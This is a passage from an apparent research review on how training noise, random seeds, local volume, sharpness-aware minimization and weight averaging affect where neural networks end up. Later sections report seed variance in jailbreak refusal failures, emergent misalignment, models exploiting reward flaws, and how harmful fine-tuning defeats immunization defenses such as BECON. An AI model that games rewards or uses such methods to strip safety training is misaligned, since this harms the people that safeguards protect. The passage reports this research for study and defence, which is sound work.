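| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
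| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient training generally shrank with more data. On the digits, the basic network's lead with full-batch training fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5. Most of the change came between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, minibatch training's lead grew again in three of the six combinations of network and data set.

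A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both accuracies rise toward 100%. For the digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both used 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both used 600. For the clothing images, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results therefore fit the explanation only partly. Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

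More data should plausibly help random sampling. Many functions fit 30 images, but most of them are wrong on other images, and each added image rules out some of them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes the same effect in terms of minima, where changing the amount of data changes the loss landscape and therefore which minima are largest. A solution found with a large data set also fits a small part of that data, but it may occupy only a tiny share of the weight settings that fit that part.

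Random sampling and ordinary training can still reach different kinds of weights when the resulting networks have equal test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares small networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. After further training on noisy data, networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

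### Training without minibatch noise

Following the gradient, even without minibatch noise, might be enough to explain the gap between guess and check and SGD. The table supports this, because full-batch training was more accurate than minibatch training in all six rows. Across all three of Pakman and colleagues' architectures, it was more accurate in 16 of 18 comparisons. But many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and both methods used Adam with the same learning rate, which may suit one of them better.

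In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks need noise in training to generalize well. According to Peleg and Hein, Geiping and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent performs comparably to SGD if one adds explicit regularization, meaning extra terms or rules that favor some solutions. This shows that good results do not require minibatch noise, but the noise could still have an effect that the added regularization reproduces. Smith and colleagues' gradient penalty, for example, recovered most of the accuracy that their networks lost at small learning rates.

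Noise could also change how likely training is to find each function, even if accuracy stays similar. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a theoretical model of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. The kernel's average error on the digits was 1.69%, close to SGD's 1.88%, but the functions it found had a combined probability of only 66% under SGD. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the difference. The comparison cannot separate the effect of noise from the effects of step size and width.

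### Measuring the volume around one trained network

Randomly sampling weights cannot find a modern language model, but one can measure the region around a trained model. Scherlis and Belrose define local volume as the probability that randomly drawn initial weights would land in the region where the network behaves almost the same as the trained one. They measure this difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, averaged over a set of inputs, and usually set the limit at 0.01. The region includes only weights reachable from the trained network in a straight line without exceeding this limit. The local learning coefficient, by contrast, describes how fast a low-loss region shrinks as the limit on loss tightens.

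The basic method picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. For a network with n weights, the ordinary volume of the region is a known constant times the average of rⁿ over all directions. Scherlis and Belrose also weight each point by its probability under the initial distribution, because a weight that never affects the output would otherwise make the volume infinite.

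The basic method almost always gives a volume that is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is proportional to the product of the radii, which is 10^1,000,000. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance r to the boundary, which is almost always about 1.4. The estimate is proportional to 1.4^1,000,000, which is about 850,000 orders of magnitude too small. Directions that point almost entirely along the long axes account for the missing volume, but a random sample will practically never include one.

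Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flat directions more often and correct the average to compensate. For large networks, they find these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. The corrected estimate is still usually too low, but the chance that it overestimates the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. The larger of two estimates for the same network is therefore almost certainly the better one.

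For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), equivalent to a separate chance of about 1 in 400 billion for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close such estimates are to the true volume. The figure also covers only the region around one particular network. The probability of drawing any language model of equal quality would include every other region where such models lie.

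The volume hypothesis predicts that networks that generalize badly have smaller local volumes. To test this, Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. One was trained normally, and the other was "poisoned" by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data well, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. Its estimated local volume was also smaller, whether or not the estimate used the improved choice of directions.

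The difference appeared only late in training. For about the first 30,000 steps, the poisoned network had the larger volume, probably because the conflicting goal slowed its learning. Local volume generally falls as a network learns, as it did throughout Pythia's training, so it is hard to compare the volumes of networks that have learned different amounts. Both estimates are also probably too low, and a larger error in one could explain part of the gap between the two classifiers.

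The experiment estimates the volume term in the formula for the odds but not the density term, so even exact volumes would not give the probability that SGD reaches a given region. SGD could still favor a smaller region if enough starting points lead there. The poisoned network was also trained with a different loss function, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary training would produce such a network.

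Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of initial weights from which training leads to a given behavior. The probability of that set is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behavior, so measuring it would test the volume hypothesis directly. They have not yet done this. For small networks, one can instead count the outcomes of many training runs, as Mingard and colleagues did.

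## What repeated runs and language models show

Training the same network many times, changing only the seed, gives direct samples from the distribution over trained networks. Researchers can collect tens of thousands of samples for small image classifiers but usually have between two and ten for language models, so their conclusions about language models are less certain.

### How much the seed matters for image classifiers

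In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of several training lengths. Runs with 64 passes through the data averaged 94.42% test accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best of these runs beat the worst by 1.4 points. Some seeds gave more than 95%, which looks like a tenth fewer errors than average.

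Most of that advantage disappears on other images. Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half and compared each run's accuracy on the two halves. Runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The best run on the first half did not beat the average on the second half.

The reason is that a run's errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were unrelated, 22.0% of the runs should get both right, and 21.8% did. A test score therefore behaves like the average of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias, and it varies even if every network is equally good. To estimate the real differences in quality, Jordan subtracts the coin-flip variance:

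real variance ≈ test-set variance − coin-flip variance

The measured standard deviation is 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that coin flips alone would give. The real standard deviation is 0.033 points, so only about 5% of the test-set variance reflects real differences between runs. Jordan found almost the same value, 0.034 points, for 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet. After only four passes through CIFAR-10, however, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the real one was 0.52.

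For problems with two classes, one can predict the coin-flip variance from the average error rate. The prediction uses a regularity that other researchers had already observed: if 30% of runs label a group of images "cat", about 30% of those images really are cats. Let q be the share of runs that answer "cat" for an image. The variance of a single answer is q(1 − q). The image is a cat with probability q, in which case a share 1 − q of the runs is wrong. Otherwise, a share q is wrong. The average error is therefore 2q(1 − q), twice the variance, and for a test set of n images

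test-set variance ≈ error rate / (2n)

For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, and it closely matched the measured variation.

Training settings can create real differences in quality between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of several learning rates, and a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling that rate raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but he estimates that it multiplied the real variance by five. He conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not make runs differ much in quality.

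### Equal test scores and different behavior

Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary test images can still differ on unusual ones. The accuracy of Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet classifiers had a real standard deviation of 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of objects. That is more than seven times the value on ordinary photos, and Jordan does not know why.

Language researchers had reported the same problem earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that copies of the language model BERT with similar test scores varied widely in how they generalized. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues found differences on stress tests, which check for particular weaknesses. Both papers are part of the background to *Random Scaling of Emergent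 Capabilities*, for which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained enough models to see the shape of the distribution.

One of their tasks shows how such differences can arise. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two different rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "the dog that can bark is asleep" becomes "is the dog that can bark asleep?" The other depends only on word order. On test sentences that distinguish the rules, a model that uses the first rule scores 100%, and one that uses the second scores 0%.

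Most of the 80 six-layer runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, although 90% of the other training sentences favored the grammatical rule. Changing this percentage changed how often runs learned each rule, but some learned the word-order rule even when all of these sentences favored the grammatical rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

The same division among runs can make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed separate clusters of successes and failures. Suppose successful runs score 90% and the others 0%. If a larger model raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the median score jumps from 0% to 90%. An experimenter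 who trains one model of each size would probably see an abrupt gain even though the chance of success rose gradually.

Researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs per mixture.

| Model | Share of multiple-choice data | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions across 80 runs |
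|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights | Above 20% | Around or above 25% in all runs |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | Around or above 25% in all runs |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mostly separate runs that learned the format from runs that did not. The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain them. The distribution of overall training loss across seeds, however, had a single smooth peak. Resetting two parts of a finished model is also a much smaller change than pretraining it from scratch.

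### Pretraining a language model ten times

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the whole of pretraining with different seeds. Their collection has 50 runs, ten for each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). Each run lasted 143,000 steps and used the same 300-billion-token dataset of English text. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

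Accuracy on standard question sets was similar across seeds, except in two runs that stood out by more than two standard deviations. Both trained models with 410 million weights and had sudden spikes in training loss. Two runs out of ten are too few to say how common such failures are at that size. Statistics of the weights showed that the two runs had deviated from the usual course of training well before their accuracy fell. However, predicting a run's final accuracy from these statistics took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation.

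Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa between models trained with different seeds was about 0.5. If models choose each of four options equally often, two models with this kappa give the same answer on about 62% of questions. Small models get many questions wrong, so part of the disagreement is probably guessing. Individual answers settled late, since a model's agreement with its own final answers kept rising until the end of training.

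Measures of gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. The researchers attribute this mainly to small or unreliable tests, not to real differences between models.

### Initial weights or data order

A seed usually fixes both the initial weights and the data order, and studies that separate them disagree about which matters more. Among the studies of image classifiers that Jordan lists, Fort and colleagues found that data order had the smaller effect when the learning rate was lower than ideal. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that fixing the initial weights made runs more alike, while fixing the data order had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order mattered more. For fine-tuning BERT, Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Dodge and colleagues in which the two contributed equally.

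Assigning each source of randomness a share of the variation may be a mistake. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a tiny change to one weight made two runs differ as much as changing every source of randomness did. Jordan confirmed this, though the result depended on the length of training. If any one source is enough to make two runs differ, holding another fixed may not make them more alike.

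In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to language models with one billion weights that had been pretrained on 100 billion tokens. Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts designed to trick it into helping with something harmful. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the rates at which the two models failed to refuse each prompt, and corrected for sampling noise.

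The researchers also pretrained some models again to separate the sources of randomness. Two reruns used the same initial weights and data order as an existing model, and two others matched it in only one of these.

| What the two models have in common, besides the training data | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 0.985 |
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 |
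| Data order only | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect on how similar the models were. Sharing both made them slightly more similar. The best comparison for that row is the correlation of 0.814 between the original models with different seeds. The reruns started from bit-identical weights, so only differences in hardware arithmetic and software could make them diverge. Those differences removed most of the similarity. This is what one would expect from Kwok and colleagues' finding that a tiny early change can send an image classifier to a different valley.

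These reruns all used one data set and copied one or two original models. Chang and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of models, so other pretraining runs might show a somewhat larger effect of the seed.

### Minibatch noise when each example appears once

Much of the evidence that minibatch noise improves networks comes from training that repeats the same examples many times. Such training can fit chance patterns in the data set, so it matters which of the many low-loss minima SGD reaches. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so each minibatch is a fresh sample and its update points, on average, toward lower loss on new text.

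In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training on repeated data with single-pass training. They trained GPT-2-small (a language model with about 124 million weights) on web text and trained two image classifiers on large data sets, with at least four runs per setting. With repeated data, large batches did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. In single-pass training, large batches had the lower loss at every step.

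The comparison is at equal numbers of steps, so in single-pass training the large-batch runs had also seen more data, which favors them. It still shows that any benefit from the noise of small batches was too weak to make up for the difference.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether small batches give a higher loss because noise leads the network to a worse region, or because the network follows the same route with more jitter. They trained GPT-2-small and one of the image classifiers with small batches, then increased the batch size partway through. The loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, shifted in time. If the small batches had led to a worse region, the loss should have stayed high. Reducing the batch size partway through had the reverse effect.

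Vyas and colleagues call the common route the "golden path". In a quadratic valley with constant noise, the average position of many SGD runs is exactly where gradient descent would be, and the spread around it only adds to the loss. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, so the golden path is a hypothesis there. They support it with evidence that networks trained at different noise levels learn similar functions. They do not claim that the weights are close, and note that dead neurons and interchangeable neurons rule out the simplest version of that claim.

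Even in single-pass training, there are reasons besides a small training loss to prefer some weights over others. Weight decay could still improve the models in these experiments even though no example was repeated, so fresh data alone doesn't explain why minibatch noise gave no benefit.

### Equal pretraining loss and different results afterward

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the true probability of each word and the lowest possible loss. They then trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights, and smaller recurrent networks, until some came close to that minimum. Models with almost the same loss differed on downstream tasks, the tasks for which developers adapt a model after pretraining:

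- Accuracy on these tasks kept rising after the pretraining loss had leveled off, in models with 41 million and 235 million weights.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss.
- Models did worse at the same loss if pretraining included an extra objective designed to harm later performance.

Flatter models, measured by the trace of the Hessian, tended to do better. Liu and colleagues also prove that minibatch SGD prefers flatter minima in this setting. The implicit gradient penalty may explain why. At the lowest possible loss, the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the words, so the penalty is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, as it is in label-noise SGD. The noise here comes from uncertainty about the next word rather than from errors added to the labels. Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unequal noise sharpens language models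 can't hold exactly at this minimum, but it might hold for real models, which are far from it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Vyas and colleagues compared losses and outputs. At the minimum that Liu and colleagues study, all models have the same loss and outputs but differ in their internal representations. A new output layer or further training builds on those representations, so different weights that compute the same function can lead to different behavior after fine-tuning.

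Neither study shows that minibatch noise causes such differences in practice. Liu and colleagues varied training time, model size and the training objective, but used a batch size of 4,096 throughout. Their theorem is about SGD, but they trained with AdamW. A more direct test would be to pretrain one model at several batch sizes until the losses were equal, then fine-tune every copy the same way.

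### Seeds in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning can be stable for one pretrained model and unstable for another of the same family. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The real standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. Training the larger model several times and keeping the best run can therefore produce a better network, while doing the same with the smaller model would mostly overfit the validation set. Other researchers suggest that warming up the learning rate, training longer at a smaller rate and correcting Adam's averages reduce this instability.

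Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance. The model generates answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so the random choices made in generating them affect all later training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment in which a simulated running robot was trained ten times with the same settings, and the runs were split into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups, even though only the random seeds differed.

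Some recent measurements on language models are much more stable. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on mathematics, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers it on programming. For models that use a search engine, *SD-Search* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) teaches a model to reason in Greek with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only small additions to the weights.

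| Source | Training | Weights | Runs | Variation in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 3 per method | Standard deviation 0.5 to 0.6 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 3 per method | Standard deviation 0.4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning | 7 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation 0.7 to 1.0 |
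| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 3 per setting | Standard deviation about 0.5 or less |
| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning | 3 billion | 5 per method | Standard deviation 0.8 |
| *SD-Search* | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 billion | 5 | Standard deviation 0.7 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | LoRA fine-tuning | 35 billion | 3 | Range 7.7 |

In the programming experiments, the larger model varied less on the same task. The table does not show that larger models or any one method are more stable in general, because the tasks differ and a standard deviation from three runs is a very rough estimate.

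The 7.7-point range in the last row was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tested. Other properties hardly varied across the same three models, which all reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length. A single run can therefore be good evidence about one property of a training method and poor evidence about another.

Starting reinforcement learning from a fixed checkpoint may reduce the variation between runs. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three runs, started from byte-identical weights, of a model that learns to locate items on a computer screen. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test.

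How many runs a comparison needs depends on the variation relative to the gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / gain)²

Detecting a gain equal to the standard deviation takes 16 runs per method. A range of 7.7 points across three runs suggests a standard deviation of roughly 4.5 points, so detecting a two-point gain would take about 80 runs per method. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a few runs are enough to detect the same gain. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat the old one by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six pairs of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, accepts single runs for measurements such as speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy.

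### Seeds and safety-relevant behavior

The few measurements for safety training show moderate variation between seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how often harmful requests succeed after a 7-billion-weight Mistral model and a Llama model are fine-tuned on a series of ordinary tasks. Across three seeds, the standard deviations were 0.5 to 2.5 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to refuse. Rates of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points between seeds, but rates of refusing harmless questions differed by up to 8 points.

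Some effects change direction between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithfulness, which here means that what a model does depends on the reasoning it writes out. The measured dependence was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. Each of the six results was statistically significant on its own. But each test sampled many answers from a single run, so it can show only that the particular model has the property, not that the reward produced it.

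The remedy is to treat each run as one data point. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) does this for models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward, with four or five runs per condition. Two of the comparisons gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with five runs on each side, because only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into equal groups separate them completely.

All of these experiments start from a fixed pretrained model, so they miss the variation from pretraining. Chang and colleagues measured that variation with 150 models of one billion weights, using 25 pretraining data sets, three pretraining seeds per data set, and two safety-training seeds per pretraining run. Pairs of models from the same pretraining run failed to refuse nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The average was 0.811 for pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data, and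 only slightly lower, 0.779, for pairs pretrained on different data. The three correlations fell in this order for all 25 data sets. Models of 150 and 300 million weights showed a similar drop between pretraining runs.

The data mattered more for how often a model failed than for which prompts it failed on. Differences between data sets accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%, all with wide uncertainty. Comparing two data sets with one model each ranked them differently from their six-model averages 23% of the time.

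An automatic judge that missed many refusals labeled the answers. Human labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run were more alike, though with a wide margin of error. All the models used one architecture and nearly all used one safety-training recipe, so it is unclear how well the result applies to much larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a contrary earlier result for BERT, in which a new pretraining seed added less disagreement on ordinary language tasks than a new fine-tuning seed did.

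Pretraining also influences emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), a pretrained model's internal activations on the test questions can predict how well aligned its answers will be after the narrow fine-tuning. The researchers also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for minima that fit the narrow task equally well but kept the model better behaved, and they found no convincing example.

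## Steering where training ends, tampering with it, and checking it

Learning rate, batch size and seed influence where training ends, but only indirectly. Developers can also steer a run toward flat minima, or release weights that are hard for anyone else to retrain. Because where training ends also depends on the data order and the random numbers, someone who tampers with either can influence the result, so outsiders may want to check how a developer trained a model.

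### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed a training method, SAM for short, that looks for flat minima directly. Instead of the loss at the current weights θ, it minimizes the highest loss within a small distance ρ:

SAM loss at θ = largest value of L(θ + ε) over all ε of length at most ρ

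In the landscape with two valleys, the loss is zero at the bottom of both, but the SAM loss there is ½hρ², where h is the curvature. With ρ = 0.2, the SAM loss is 0.02 in the wide valley and 0.5 in the narrow one.

Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so each SAM step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g of a minibatch at the current weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/|g|.
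3. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary step with the gradient from the uphill point.

This takes two gradient computations per step, so training requires about twice as much compute. The method also ignores how the uphill move depends on θ. When Foret and colleagues included this dependence in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

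For small ρ, the gradient at the uphill point is about g + ρHg/|g|, where H is the minibatch Hessian. This is the gradient of the minibatch loss plus ρ|g|, so SAM roughly adds a penalty of

ρ × average of |minibatch gradient|

Ordinary SGD has an implicit penalty of η/4 times the average squared norm of the minibatch gradient, where η is the learning rate. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) has a similar penalty, but a developer can set its strength without changing the learning rate.

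Foret and colleagues compared SAM with standard training on image classifiers, using five runs per setting for the results on clean labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they let standard training make up to twice as many passes through the data, because SAM needs more computation per pass.

| Network and data | Test error, standard training | Test error, SAM |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
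| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 epochs | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomly changed | 31.2% | 6.6% |

SAM gave the largest gain on data with wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. It also reached flatter minima, as intended. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 24 after standard training and 1.0 after SAM training.

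Foret and colleagues also found that the network usually did better on new data when they computed a separate uphill move for each smaller group of examples. Smaller groups have noisier gradients, so part of SAM's benefit may come from penalizing gradient noise rather than from the flatness of the full training loss.

### Weight averaging

Another method, which takes less computation, is to average the weights from many points late in a run. In the earlier problem with two training examples, SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 is typically 0.23 from the minimum, but the average of 1,000 successive positions is typically only about 0.03 away. Lowering the learning rate would also reduce the distance, but each step would then move the weights less.

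In an exactly quadratic valley, averaging SGD's positions lowers the loss but can't lower the sharpness, because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a real network the curvature varies, and the positions may lie around the edge of a low-loss region whose center is flatter. According to Foret and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) showed that averaging can lead to flatter minima that also do better on new data.

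Averaging works only after the run has settled in one valley. The valley bottoms at −2 and 2 both have zero loss, but their average, 0, has a loss of 2.

### Whether flatter minima do better on new data

The usual argument for flat minima is that new data change the loss landscape slightly and move its minimum, which adds less loss in a flat valley than in a sharp one. If the minimum moves by 0.1, a network that stays at the old minimum has an extra loss of 0.005 in a valley with curvature 1, and 0.125 in one with curvature 25.

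Keskar and colleagues found that large-batch training lowers accuracy on test data and that the drop correlates with sharper minima. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) call this work seminal in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. A comparison of many small image classifiers, done after Keskar and colleagues' work, also found a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, though other researchers criticized its method for hiding cases where the correlation fails.

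Andriushchenko and colleagues avoided the rescaling problem by using adaptive sharpness, which allows larger changes to larger weights. In the network with output a × w × x, increasing both weights by 5% changes their product from 1 to 1.1025, whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Adaptive sharpness is therefore the same for both pairs, unlike the ordinary trace.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of the network's outputs. A classifier with no training errors can lower both its cross-entropy loss and its sharpness by scaling up its outputs, without changing any of its predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after rescaling the outputs to a standard size.

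Neither version predicted test error well. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different regularization and augmentation, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and the language model BERT. Overall, sharpness correlated more strongly with settings such as the learning rate than with test error. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data unlike the training data.

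SAM could still improve networks even if flatness doesn't explain why. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three possible situations in networks with two layers:

- Flatness provably leads to good results on new data.
- Some of the flattest networks do badly on new data, and so do the networks that sharpness-minimizing training finds.
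- Some of the flattest networks do badly on new data, but sharpness-minimizing training still finds networks that do well.

Wen and colleagues show that training methods that seek flat minima can find solutions that generalize well even when some of the flattest minima generalize poorly. In such cases, the method must favor some useful property besides flatness. They conclude that the relationship between flatness and generalization depends on the data and the architecture.

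In recent work, flatter valleys had lower test loss in Yang and colleagues' small classifiers, but the sharper solutions in Xu and colleagues' deep linear networks computed the same function as the flatter ones. Low sharpness is therefore weak evidence that a particular network will work well, even if methods that reduce sharpness often help.

### Released weights that resist retraining

Once a model's weights are released, anyone can fine-tune it, and fine-tuning on examples of harmful behavior can undo its safety training. Some researchers try to prevent this through model immunization, which means choosing weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress while ordinary fine-tuning still works.

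One approach uses the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, and progress along the flattest direction is then slow. For gradient descent on a loss that curves upward in every direction, with a suitable learning rate,

squared distance after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × squared distance at the start

With κ = 10, this bound falls by half in 7 steps. With κ = 10,000, it takes 6,931 steps.

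*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses the condition number to define immunization against an attacker who keeps the model's features fixed and trains a new linear output layer. Immunization must make the condition number much higher on the harmful task without raising it on the useful task, and must leave performance on the useful task about the same.

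Rescaling features can sometimes immunize a model. Suppose a model has two uncorrelated features, with variances 1 and 100 on the useful task and 100 and 1 on the harmful task. With squared error, the curvatures are proportional to these variances, so κ is 100 for both tasks. Multiplying the first feature by 10 multiplies its variance by 100. The useful task then has a variance of 100 for both features and a κ of 1, while the harmful task has variances of 10,000 and 1 and a κ of 10,000. If the features had the same variances on both tasks, any change would affect both tasks equally, so immunization would be impossible.

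Zheng and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using the recognition of car models as a stand-in for a harmful task. In ResNet18, the condition number for cars rose by a factor of 2.4, while the one for ImageNet fell by 30%. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 68.2% to 62.4%. A vision transformer gave better results: the condition number for cars rose by a factor of 7.9, and ImageNet accuracy increased slightly. The theory covers only linear features, and the attacker in these tests trained only a new output layer, although an attacker with the weights can train the whole network.

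A high condition number κ also doesn't guarantee slow progress. Take the loss ½(10,000x² + y²), which has κ = 10,000, and start from x = y = 1. With a learning rate of 1/10,000, one step of gradient descent reduces the loss from 5,000.5 to about 0.5, even though y barely moves. The bound limits the distance to the exact minimum, but an attacker only needs to make the loss low enough.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore also try to place the released weights on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small. During safety training, their method, BECON, simulates a short step that lowers the harmful loss, then penalizes the size of the drop. For a small step of length ρ, the drop is about ρ times the size of the gradient of that loss. The computation resembles SAM's, except that the simulated step goes downhill.

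In one test, an attacker fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights through a company's fine-tuning service. A fifth of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, and the rest were math problems. After ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%.

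The protection was much weaker against an attacker who had the weights and could train on harmful examples for as long as they liked. Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks. The table gives the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning:

| Passes through the harmful data | BECON | RepNoise | TAR |
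|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 13.0% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 27.5% | 15.7% | 54.5% |
| 50 | 50.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% |
| 100 | 52.5% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Higher learning rates also weakened the protection. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. BECON also lowered accuracy on some ordinary tests, including a drop from 76.3% to 71.7% on a set of science questions. Their theory assumes full-batch gradient descent, but the attacks used AdamW, which partly compensates for small gradients by rescaling them.

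### Limits of slowing an attacker down

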